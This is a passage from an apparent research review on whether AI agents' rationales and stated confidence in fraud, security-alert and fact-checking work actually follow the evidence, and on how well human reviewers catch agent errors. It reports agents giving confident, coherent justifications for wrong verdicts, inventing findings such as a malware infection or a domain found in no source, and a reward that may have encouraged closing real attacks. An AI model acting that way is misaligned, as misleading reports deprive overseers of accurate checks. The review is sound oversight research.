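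When the team changed the articles, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of the 1,792 removals and insertions. It did so in 78.5% of the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged, which is why the researchers call the probe a lie detector. But the probe reads activations from the same runs that produced the stated probabilities. If one run happens to be more confident than another, both numbers can rise even if the article had no effect. The agreement shows that the probe follows the model's confidence, but attributing the movement to the evidence requires the same unaltered reruns. Customers of closed models can't use probes because they don't have access to the activations.

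Tests of a larger version of the forecaster gave some evidence that its answer often forms before it writes any reasoning. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of test questions, and the reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. It could still have used the news, because the articles were already in the prompt. The smaller model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. An answer can therefore depend on the evidence even when the reasoning written afterwards has little effect on it.

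### Comparing the designs

| | X-ray masking | Triage checkpoints | News removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Huang and colleagues | Srirag and colleagues | Sarfati and colleagues |
| Sample | 77 cases, one agent | 475 conversations, six models | 1,303 removals from 354 questions, one model |
| What changed | One region of the image | The amount of conversation | One article |
| Noise floor | None | No repeat runs, but intervals across conversations | For the wording, but not for the probability |
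| What it can establish | The output may respond to the masked image | More conversation didn't improve the average result | Which articles might matter, pending unaltered reruns |

The triage result is the most secure of the three, partly because its claim is the most modest. It compares average performance across hundreds of conversations, so it doesn't depend on attributing any one verdict to any one piece of evidence. An analyst would want to know which source moved a particular estimate and whether the explanation revealed it, and the news study comes closest to testing this. It lacks a noise floor, but one would be easy to add.

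Zeng and Zhang ran a better-controlled test. In 4,545 updates on intensive-care patients, they held the previous estimate fixed and changed only the new breathing measurements. Worsening measurements at three strengths raised the estimated risk by 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, and improving ones lowered it by 12, 19 and 26. Neutral additions changed nothing, and redundant ones moved the estimate by an average of 0.74 points. The estimate therefore changed with the content, direction and strength of the evidence, which a reaction to extra text can't explain.

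Even so, the model was only slightly better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. On the real records, it gave the higher risk to the patient who needed one in about 54.5% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

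## Fraud and alert triage: whether rationales and stated confidence track the evidence

Banks and payment companies often use a trained classifier to score every transaction for fraud. An agent can investigate the doubtful ones and accept the classifier's answer or override it with a written justification. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, July 2026) tested whether such overrides improve on the classifier.

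The transactions come from PaySim, a simulation of a mobile-money service with 6.36 million transactions, of which 8,213 are fraudulent. The classifier was nearly perfect at first because of how the simulator calculated balances: the sender's change in balance matched the amount sent in 99% of frauds but only 21% of legitimate transactions. Sharma removed the sender's balances before the main tests, so neither the classifier nor the agent could use this shortcut.

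### Eight overrides

The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, and received only a case number. Its four tools returned the transaction's details, the classifier's score with the five features that contributed most to it, the transfers around the two accounts, and the distance to the most similar known fraudulent and legitimate transactions. The agent could answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". Sharma gave it 60 cases that the classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent.

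The agent was right in 39 cases, compared with 43 for a rule that calls every score of 0.5 or more "fraud". The agent disagreed with the rule in eight cases, each time changing "fraud" to "not fraud". These changes cleared two legitimate transactions but let six frauds through.

Eight cases are few, and a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time if each side were equally likely to be right. But the overrides should have done better than even to be worth having. The classifier was wrong in 17 of the 60 cases, so reversing eight of its answers at random would have corrected two or three of them on average. The agent's investigations did no better than that. (This assumes that the classifier's "fraud" answers were wrong about as often as its answers overall.)

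One case was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders might be suspicious. It then answered "not fraud" because the nearest legitimate transaction (distance 0.014) was closer than the nearest fraudulent one (0.072).

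All eight rationales cited the same comparison of distances, which is weaker evidence than it looks. PaySim has about 770 legitimate transactions for every fraud. If the proportions are at all similar among the reference examples, almost any transaction, including most frauds, will be close to a legitimate one.

Sharma concludes that a coherent rationale was no sign of better judgement and was "a source of misplaced confidence". The first claim is well supported, since the agent wrote a coherent rationale for every override and most of the overrides were wrong. The second is an inference, because nobody used the rationales to decide a case. (The next section covers trials with human reviewers.) Sharma also writes that persuasiveness and correctness were "shown here to be independent", but this is an overstatement because the study didn't measure persuasiveness.

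Like the rationale, the list of steps didn't help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, because the agent called the same four tools in the same order in all 60 investigations. We also don't know whether the distances caused the overrides, as the agent claimed in its rationales. Sharma didn't withhold any evidence from the agent, and doesn't report how often it answered "fraud" when a legitimate transaction was closer. Rerunning the eight cases without the distance tool would be an easy test.

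The agent never chose to escalate, so Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent overrides a score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule flagged two of the six wrong overrides and none of the correct ones, but Sharma designed it after seeing these cases.

### What a closing threshold assumes

If neither the rationale nor the steps show which verdicts to trust, an organisation may turn to the agent's stated confidence and close only the alerts that the agent confidently calls benign. How confident it should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the standard rule, which is to escalate if

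P(attack) ≥ cost of a needless escalation / (cost of a needless escalation + cost of a missed attack).

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as escalating needlessly, the agent should escalate when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 0.09. It should therefore close an alert only when it is more than 91% sure that the alert is benign. A closing threshold of 0.7 would make sense only if a missed attack were about 2.3 times as bad as a needless escalation, and few security teams would accept that ratio.

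Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used that threshold in a simulated company with 200 employees and 35 log sources. Other software first combined weak signals into alerts. A language model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. It returned a verdict, a confidence and the events it relied on. The alert was closed if the verdict was "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7. A stricter version required a confidence of at least 0.9 and an alert risk score below 0.9. Canale also tested an agent that looked up events and background itself.

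The table compares the closed alerts with what the stated confidence implies. If "benign" at 0.7 or more were accurate, at most 30% of the closed alerts would be attacks. (The false alarms closed follow from the published daily rates, and the attack alerts are those that showed the model at least one event from the attack.)

| Model | Confidence needed to close | False alarms closed, of 49 | Attack alerts closed | Attacks among closed alerts | Attacks left with no alert, of 39 |
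|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 45 | 31 of 59 | 41% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.7 | 44 | 21 of 59 | 32% | 12 |
| Gemini 4, agent with tools | 0.7 | 35 | 18 of 46 | 34% | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stricter version | 0.9 | 38 | 17 of 59 | 31% | 11 |

The last row shows the harm from over-confidence most clearly. A threshold of 0.9 is right when a missed attack is nine times as bad as a needless review. If the model's confidence had been accurate, at most 10% of the 55 closed alerts would have been attacks, and closing them would have done no net harm. In fact 17 were attacks. Some of those attacks had other alerts that stayed open, but 11 had none left in the analysts' queue. Counting only those 11 as missed, the policy saved 38 needless reviews but did as much harm as 99 of them.

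Flash-Lite's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time, and Gemini 4's scored 0.18.

Attacks are far more common in Canale's simulation than on a real network, and more than half of these alerts came from attacks, which affects how well calibrated the model appears. Suppose Gemini 4 kept closing 36% of attack alerts and 90% of false alarms, as it did here, but only one alert in a hundred was an attack. Then only about 0.4% of the closed alerts would be attacks, and a confidence of 0.7 would look far too low. The model would still be closing over a third of the attack alerts. A security team that checked only whether closed alerts were usually harmless would be reassured by the same behaviour that looks alarming in the table.

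Stated confidence can also carry no information. Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts in which the confidence was always 0.9. The model then stated 0.9 every time, even though it closed 11% of attack alerts of types it had seen in training and 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen.

Further training by reinforcement learning raised the second figure to between 43% and 86% in six runs. The reward may have encouraged this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was a false alarm and lost 1 if it was an attack, while sending it to review earned 0 for a false alarm and 0.5 for an attack. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* on average and review scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. However, when Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack so that closing scored higher only when *p* was below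 0.15, the model closed fewer unfamiliar attacks in one run and slightly more in another.

Canale's recommended system relies less on the model's stated confidence. It sends the riskiest alerts to analysts without using the model, and it gets better alerts from the earlier software. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, though it lost 4 of 23 in three new simulations. Two versions of the small model always stated a confidence of 0.9, but one lost 15 of the 25 attacks and the other lost none.

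### Measured calibration of security judgements

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) asked models to write code for 100 security-sensitive tasks and then state the probability that the code was secure. They tested whether it was secure.

| Model | Calibration error | Insecure code rated at least 80% likely to be secure, as a share of all code |
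|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 38% |

On tasks that involved whole software projects, the errors were about 0.7 for all three models. (Elsewhere the paper gives lower errors on the 100 tasks, between 0.16 and 0.43, for what appears to be the same measure.)

Part of this over-confidence may come from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code worked, but counted any code that failed its functional tests as insecure, so a model could answer the question perfectly and still seem over-confident. Leaving out the code that didn't work improved calibration, which is consistent with this explanation. The first two models are also old, from 2024 and early 2025, and judging one's own code is a different task from judging an alert.

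Newer models can be much better calibrated. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested "decision models", which appeared in September 2026. These models read an input once and return a probability, without writing out reasoning or running searches. When judging whether a web request was an attack, TypeSafe's Jev had a calibration error of 0.08 and Cloudflare's Clef had an error of 0.07.

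These errors apply when attacks and harmless requests are equally common. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a stated 90% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%, because the stated odds of 9 to 1 must be multiplied by the 1 to 999 odds that a request is an attack. The probabilities also depend on the kind of traffic. On an older collection of artificial requests, Jev gave 92% of the harmless ones a probability of attack above 0.5.

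A low average error can also hide the mistakes that matter most. *Lev-3B* (2026) reports that its small model for judging system logs had mostly lower calibration errors than three hosted decision models on log sources left out of its training, but missed about 1,900 abnormal sessions with high confidence.

The most realistic results come from *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company CrowdStrike that used alerts labelled by analysts. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to reason about an alert and then classify it. Once the model had written "the detection is malicious", the probability of its next word was close to 100%, whether or not the model was right. They therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimate the probability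 that the verdict was correct.

CrowdStrike's analysts were willing to close alerts automatically if 98% of those closed were benign. Khanna and colleagues used two weeks of alerts to set a threshold that met this target for a model that gave its reasoning. In the following week, only 90.8% of the alerts it closed were benign, so about 9% were real threats. A simpler model that gave a label without reasoning still met the target, at 98.3%, but it closed only 22% of the benign alerts, compared with 65% for the model that gave its reasoning.

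Khanna and colleagues credit the second model's access to the reasoning for much of the improvement. This is plausible, but the simpler system lacked both the reasoning and the second model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Giving the second model the alert and the verdict without the reasoning would test the claim.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention replaces a hand-picked confidence threshold with one calculated from past cases. The alert goes to a person unless that threshold leaves exactly one possible label.

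1. Take some past alerts with known labels, say 200, and have the model give a probability for each possible label.
2. Score each alert as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct label, so a high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose a target error rate α, say 5%, and sort the scores. The cut-off is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, which is the 191st of 200.
4. For a new alert, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
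5. If one label remains, return it. If none or several remain, pass the alert to a person.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to remain. If "benign" has a probability of 0.9 and "malicious" 0.1, only "benign" remains and the software closes the alert. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, both labels remain and a person decides. If the cut-off were 0.4, a label would need at least 0.6, and neither would remain in the second case.

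The rule guarantees that the probability of returning a wrong label is at most α. If the only remaining label is wrong, the rule must have excluded the correct one, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the new alert must be exchangeable with the past ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of cases.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that a system could meet this guarantee by passing every alert to a person. The 5% is a share of all alerts, not of the ones handled automatically, so software that handled only 5% of alerts could get every one of them wrong and still meet the guarantee. Li therefore also requires a minimum share of automatic decisions. With at least 80% automated and a target of 5%, at most 5/80, or 6.25%, of the automatic decisions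 can be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the accepted answers.

Li tested the rule with six open models on three collections of network attacks. For 65 of 72 combinations of model, collection and target error rate, the error rate stayed within the target in all five random splits of the data. At a target of 5%, the software labelled 83% of alerts correctly without a person. However, the task was to name the type of attack, and Li left out all harmless traffic, so the results do not cover attacks closed as benign.

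When most alerts are harmless, a single error target gives little protection against closing real attacks. If 2% of alerts are attacks, a system that closes every alert is wrong only 2% of the time and meets a 5% target. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore calculated separate cut-offs for attacks and harmless requests, which keeps the share of attacks the system closes to at most 5%.

Even this limit fails for new kinds of attack, which aren't exchangeable with old ones. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained a ModernBERT detector and set its cut-offs without any examples of path traversal, an attack that tricks a website into revealing files outside its public folders. Their figures imply that the rule closed at least 44% of these attacks, compared with a target of 5%.

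An investigation also involves many decisions. If each of five steps has a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%, adding up the risks guarantees only that no more than 25% of investigations contain an error. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) looks for tighter ways to combine such guarantees. An organisation can avoid the problem by applying the rule only to the final verdict, but then the earlier steps have no guarantee.

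Strict targets for missed cases can also leave most of the work to people. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of detecting malicious instructions hidden in text, the systems missed at most 1% of attacks only when they escalated a very large share of inputs.

The calculation doesn't use the evidence that the agent cites. On ALERT-BENCH, two rule numbers identify nearly all the attacks, so an agent could meet the guarantee by reading only the rule number on each alert while citing arbitrary log entries. The guarantee therefore limits how often the verdicts are wrong, but doesn't show that the cited evidence affected them.

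### Removing the evidence and checking the confidence

One experiment can address both questions by removing the decisive evidence and measuring whether the stated confidence falls. For decisions to close an alert, the important cases are those where a record provides a harmless explanation for suspicious activity. Suppose an agent investigates a large download at night, finds a ticket that schedules a backup for that time, and answers "benign, 0.95", which is above the 0.9 threshold for closing the alert. The tester then removes every copy of the ticket and runs the agent again.

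| Answer without the ticket (invented) | What happens to the alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign, 0.60" | A person gets it | The confidence followed the evidence |
| "Benign, 0.95" | The software closes it again | The agent didn't need the ticket, or found the same fact elsewhere |
| "Malicious, 0.95" | A person gets it | The verdict depended on the ticket, but losing an explanation doesn't make an attack 95% certain |

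The tester should convert every answer to a probability of attack, because the third agent's stated confidence stayed the same while that probability rose from 5% to 95%. The test also needs unaltered reruns and runs with an irrelevant record removed, for the same reasons as in the earlier experiments.

The tester can also remove the evidence and measure calibration again over many cases. If the share of correct verdicts falls from 95% to 70% while average confidence stays at 0.95, the calibration error rises from zero to 0.25. The agent was well calibrated only when it had the evidence, and reviewers could not tell from its confidence that its verdicts had become less reliable.

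Some developers already tell their agents to state less confidence when they have less evidence, as this test requires. Tsegai and colleagues instruct the component of AIDA that gives the final verdict to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts "directly supported by evidence", and to use 0.5 to 0.7 when the evidence is thin. Removing the evidence and checking whether the stated confidence falls would show whether the component follows this instruction.

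None of these fraud and security studies ran the full test, although Zeng and Zhang did something similar with intensive-care data. In one of two that came close, Kisielewicz and colleagues made "benign twins" of 62 malicious web requests by replacing only the attack with an ordinary value, such as a search term or a file name. Jev still escalated 37% of the twins, far above the study's 5% limit for ordinary traffic. Its probability of attack evidently depended partly on other features of the request, such as an unusual address, and would often have stayed high without the attack.

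Canale removed the background on employees, such as their roles, usual hours and whether they were on call, from what Flash-Lite received. With the background, 22 of the 73 attacks in the simulation still had an open alert after triage. Without it, about 15 did, and the number of false alarms was the same. The model closed more of the real attacks when it had less evidence, even though having less should have made it more hesitant to close alerts. Canale does not report the effect on confidence.

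## Human reviewers: what they catch when they read the evidence

Sharma's claim that rationales create misplaced confidence needs testing on people. Several researchers have observed or tested people making decisions with an AI system's output in front of them.

### An assistant in a working security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier-1 analysts. The team built an investigating agent called the Companion, which runs on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The Companion reads a ticket, looks up the outside address in threat databases, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and finds out whose device that is. It then drafts a report with an assessment and a recommended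 action. Its tools can only read data.

Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They chose which tickets to give it, and three of them handled 100 of the 108.

The researchers scored each draft by the words it shared with the analyst's final report, ignoring word order. The median score was 96.7%, though a report written from scratch about the same incident still scores around 50%. Analysts used the draft's text verbatim in 35 tickets, partly in 63 and not at all in 10.

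Analysts ran only three tickets through the Companion in the first four weeks, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The researchers then added a screenshot of each page the Companion consulted, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of all tickets. Other things also changed over those months, including the instructions, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. The tool takes each screenshot and the text-only model can't make one up, so a screenshot shows that the query ran and what came back, but not what the model did with the result.

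The published counts imply the following comparison of verdicts.

| Companion's draft | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The verdicts matched in 72 tickets. In 29, one verdict was uncertain and the other wasn't. In the remaining 7, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

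The first row matters most for missed attacks. Analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts, so either the Companion never wrongly cleared an alert or the analysts missed every case where it did. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study doesn't show which.

In one of the seven conflicts, the Companion was plainly wrong. A Windows machine had contacted a public website that shows visitors their internet address. The detection rule flags this because some data-stealing malware uses such sites to report where its victim is. The alert linked to a database page about one such piece of malware as documentation, identifying it by its hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents. The Companion looked up the hash and reported the malware as though it were on the machine. Nothing connected the malware to the machine, and the draft itself included a statement that no matching activity had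 been found there.

A screenshot of that page would have been authentic, but the record was about something else, like the wrong charge in Lin and colleagues' refund tasks.

Banstola and colleagues regard the other six conflicts as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from an address with no bad reputation at a large cloud provider. The Companion and the analyst reached opposite conclusions from the same facts.

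On another ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. It looked like any other finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the domain had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. But this is one case, and on 91 of the 108 tickets the analyst sent the Companion no messages after the opening request.

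### What agreement leaves open

The analysts could see the draft when they decided, so their verdicts aren't independent of it, as the researchers acknowledge. An analyst who agrees with a draft may have checked the evidence, trusted the Companion, or already known the answer.

Students use Cloudflare tunnels to make a program on their own computer reachable from the internet, and attackers use them too. The Companion rated 15 alerts about these tunnels as uncertain, and analysts closed all 15 as benign. The analysts knew that tunnels are ordinary on a university network, which the Companion could not have learned from any tool.

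Suppose someone had added a line to the Companion's instructions saying that tunnels are usually harmless. It could then have fetched the same records, answered "benign" and matched the analyst on all 15 tickets, even though neither verdict depended on those records.

Analysts often included the Companion's evidence in their final reports while disagreeing with its recommended action, so including it doesn't show that it persuaded them. In the 34 tickets where they rejected the recommended action, median text reuse was still 94.2%, compared with 97.2% where they kept it. Reuse fell much further, to 67.9%, only when the verdicts conflicted outright.

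### Planted mistakes in phishing triage

Measuring what reviewers catch requires knowing which drafts are wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, arranged this for Microsoft's own agent by planting mistakes. The trial had 167 professional analysts, who each judged 25 reported emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict and a short written justification, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. (The rest saw the emails in the agent's order but none of its output.)

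The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached generic justifications that fitted the emails and avoided obvious contradictions.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | 12% | 18% |
| "Not malicious", correctly | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 46% | 17% |

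A false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed a phishing email, while a false "malicious" verdict made no clear difference. Liu and Gao's code-auditing models showed a similar asymmetry.

The two groups also saw the emails in different orders. Analysts with the agent saw the planted "not malicious" verdicts later in the session, after the "malicious" ones, which may explain part of the gap. These analysts saw the verdict and the justification together, so the trial can't show which of the two misled them.

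Bono concludes that having analysts review emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, because analysts tend to agree with the agent. The benefit looks larger in the trial's own figures. If the agent catches 80% of phishing emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they stop about 70%. If analysts also reviewed the cleared emails, they would catch 54% of the 20% that the agent missed, raising the total to about 81%. This may not be worth their time, since most cleared emails are harmless.

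### Which parts of the output help a fact-checker

An agent's report combines records, reasoning, a verdict and often a confidence level. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested these parts separately at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and could search the web themselves. The AI assistant they used, a specially trained version of the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

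Nine groups saw different parts of this output and a tenth saw none of it, with about 72 people per group. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of them. The table shows how often the human raters were right.

| What raters saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
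| Evidence alone (search results and quotations) | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning | at least about 78% | about 53–57% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% |

(The approximate figures follow from the paper's statistical models and overall averages.)

Evidence alone raised reviewers' accuracy by 8 points when the assistant was right and did not detectably lower it when the assistant was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. With reasoning but no verdicts, the drop was smaller and could be due to chance.

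Raters who saw only the evidence scored 79.3% when the assistant was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Weighted by how often the assistant was right, these figures average 73.3%, which matches the reported overall result. The same calculation for raters without help gives about 67.3%, also as reported, although one chart's caption says 69.3%. The small gain when the assistant was wrong comes from only about 111 sentences, so evidence alone may slightly help or slightly harm raters in those cases.

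Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong, even when they were paid a bonus for accuracy.

In a later round, evidence alone no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output made them less accurate. The same pool of raters had more practice by then, and their unassisted accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to this practice. Luck may also have contributed to the original result, because evidence alone was the best of nine forms of help. If none of them had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would still look this good or this bad (p = 0.023) about one time in five.

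A current model would make fewer mistakes than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its mistakes might be harder to spot, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. Reviewers' tendency to follow a stated verdict is more likely to persist with newer models, since it depends on the reviewers as well as the model.

For alert triage, the result suggests showing analysts the records before the agent's verdict. An analyst who reaches a conclusion from the records alone can give an independent opinion on whether the records support that verdict, but still can't tell whether the agent used them.

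Readers are also poor judges of whether an explanation has shown them how an AI system reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics questions. One group saw the reasoning R1 wrote before answering. Another saw a justification written afterwards by a different model, which was given only the answer it had to defend. In 83% of cases, raters said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

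Another group saw arguments for and against each answer. They accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, while people who saw only the answer accepted 54.2%. Palod and colleagues recommend this format, but each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a similar format neither helped nor harmed.

### Auditing a chatbot with an agent's help

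An AI system can also influence reviewers earlier, by suggesting where to look. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping chatbot, such as recommending a supplement as a replacement for medication. Most had never done this kind of work. Each student spent 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half had the helpers first. One helper suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and the third drafted a report.

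The helpers broadened the search. With them, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5 and covered 3.1 product categories instead of 2.5, but the number of failure types barely changed. Students' average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, though 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without the helpers.

Some of this may have been learning. Even the attacks students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the helpers were available and 4.4% when they weren't. But six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, for example by leading them to write new attacks in the same style.

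When judging the replies, students mostly accepted what the helpers gave them. The flagging helper reported a failure in 275 of 310 replies. Students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Many of the flags were probably false, so this close agreement isn't reassuring. Only 51 of the 310 attacks produced the intended failure, so at least 224 flags were on replies where the attack hadn't worked. Some of those replies may have contained a different failure. Still, students gave at least 213 of them the same label as the helper, and several complained that the helper flagged harmless replies.

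Park and colleagues didn't record what students would have chosen before seeing the flag, so the 96% includes cases where they would have agreed anyway. The students also had less reason to be careful than the university's security analysts, who sign their reports. The analysts changed the Companion's verdict in a third of tickets.

### Picking out the step that mattered

None of these studies asked people to judge whether the evidence had caused the AI system's answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg came closest in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They took the reasoning that two models had written while solving school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. They then showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which deletion had changed it.

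Participants chose the correct answer 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a scientific education or familiarity with AI reasoning. Their accuracy did depend on the model, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B.

The low scores need careful reading, as one question shows. In the problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the more natural choice, a sentence where the model restates the sprint length, made no difference, presumably because the problem also gives that length.

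The restated length was therefore redundant evidence. A participant who chose it may have correctly identified the fact the model was using, but Levy and colleagues tested which sentence was necessary.

No published study appears to have given reviewers a mix of real investigation trails, some that caused the agent's verdict and some that didn't, and asked them to tell the two apart.

### A test with real investigation trails

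Such an experiment could work as follows.

1. An agent investigates several hundred alerts whose true causes are known.
2. The researchers rerun each investigation 100 times unaltered, 100 times with every copy of the cited facts removed, and 100 times with those facts changed to support the opposite verdict.
3. They label a trail "used" if either change lowers the probability of the original verdict by at least 0.5, and "unused" if both lower it by less than 0.1. They leave out the trails in between.
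4. Security analysts read a random mixture of used and unused trails. For each one, they say whether the agent would have returned the same verdict without this evidence, and how sure they are.

The runs with changed facts are included because "benign" may be the agent's default verdict, in which case it would stay the same whatever evidence was deleted. If the agent returns its verdict in about 95% of runs in two conditions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, small enough to distinguish the two kinds of trail. Each alert in a test set needs these 300 runs only once.

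The labels have to come from these reruns, because expert readers may not agree. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators read records of agents' work and judged whether the agent had really verified something. Their agreement was only κ = 0.29, where 0 is chance.

The used and unused trails should be similar in alert type, verdict, length, accuracy, and how well the records support the verdict. Otherwise, analysts could do well just by spotting thin or mistaken reports. That skill is valuable, but it involves judging whether the evidence supports the verdict rather than whether it caused it. The researchers can test it separately with trails like the Companion's report on the malware hash.

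The detection rate is the share of unused trails that analysts identify as unused, and the false-alarm rate is the share of used trails that they wrongly call unused. Both are needed because an analyst who calls every trail unused has a detection rate of 100%. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for an analyst who guesses.

Suppose analysts detect 60% of unused trails with a false-alarm rate of 20%, which would be a good result. If 10 in every 100 trails are unused in practice, analysts would flag 6 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 used ones, so three quarters of their flags would be wrong.

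The researchers should also record how long reviewers take and how confident they are, without treating either as a sign of accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people tried to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations of varying correctness. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their success at predicting the decisions only when the explanations were fully correct.

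Random assignment to three groups would make the results easier to interpret.

| Group | What analysts see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Verdict and trail together | Measures what reading achieves now |
| Evidence first | Trail alone, then the verdict once they have given their own | Tests whether the order helps |
| Rerun results | Report plus how often the verdict survived each change | Checks that analysts understand the question |

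The third group should score close to 100%. If it doesn't, low scores in the other two may only mean that the question was confusing. Each group should also do a second round after getting feedback on its answers, since practice changed the results for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers.

With 60 analysts per group, each judging 12 trails of each kind, the standard error of a group's score would be 2.6 points if all judgements were independent. Differences among analysts and among trails might raise it to about 5 points. The experiment could then reliably detect a score of 14 points or more, but would probably miss a score of 4 or 5.

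A score near zero could mean that analysts overlook clues in the trails or that there are none to find. To help tell which, the researchers could train a classifier on other labelled trails and test it on the ones the analysts read. If the classifier did well, analysts might be able to learn the same clues. If it also failed, better training for analysts would be less likely to help.

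## What a report must contain to serve as a check on the agent

An oversight artifact is a record that a person or institution relies on to check an AI system's decision. An agent's report can serve as one only if its reader can trace each finding to the log entry that establishes it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this link evidence binding and tests what happens when it is missing.

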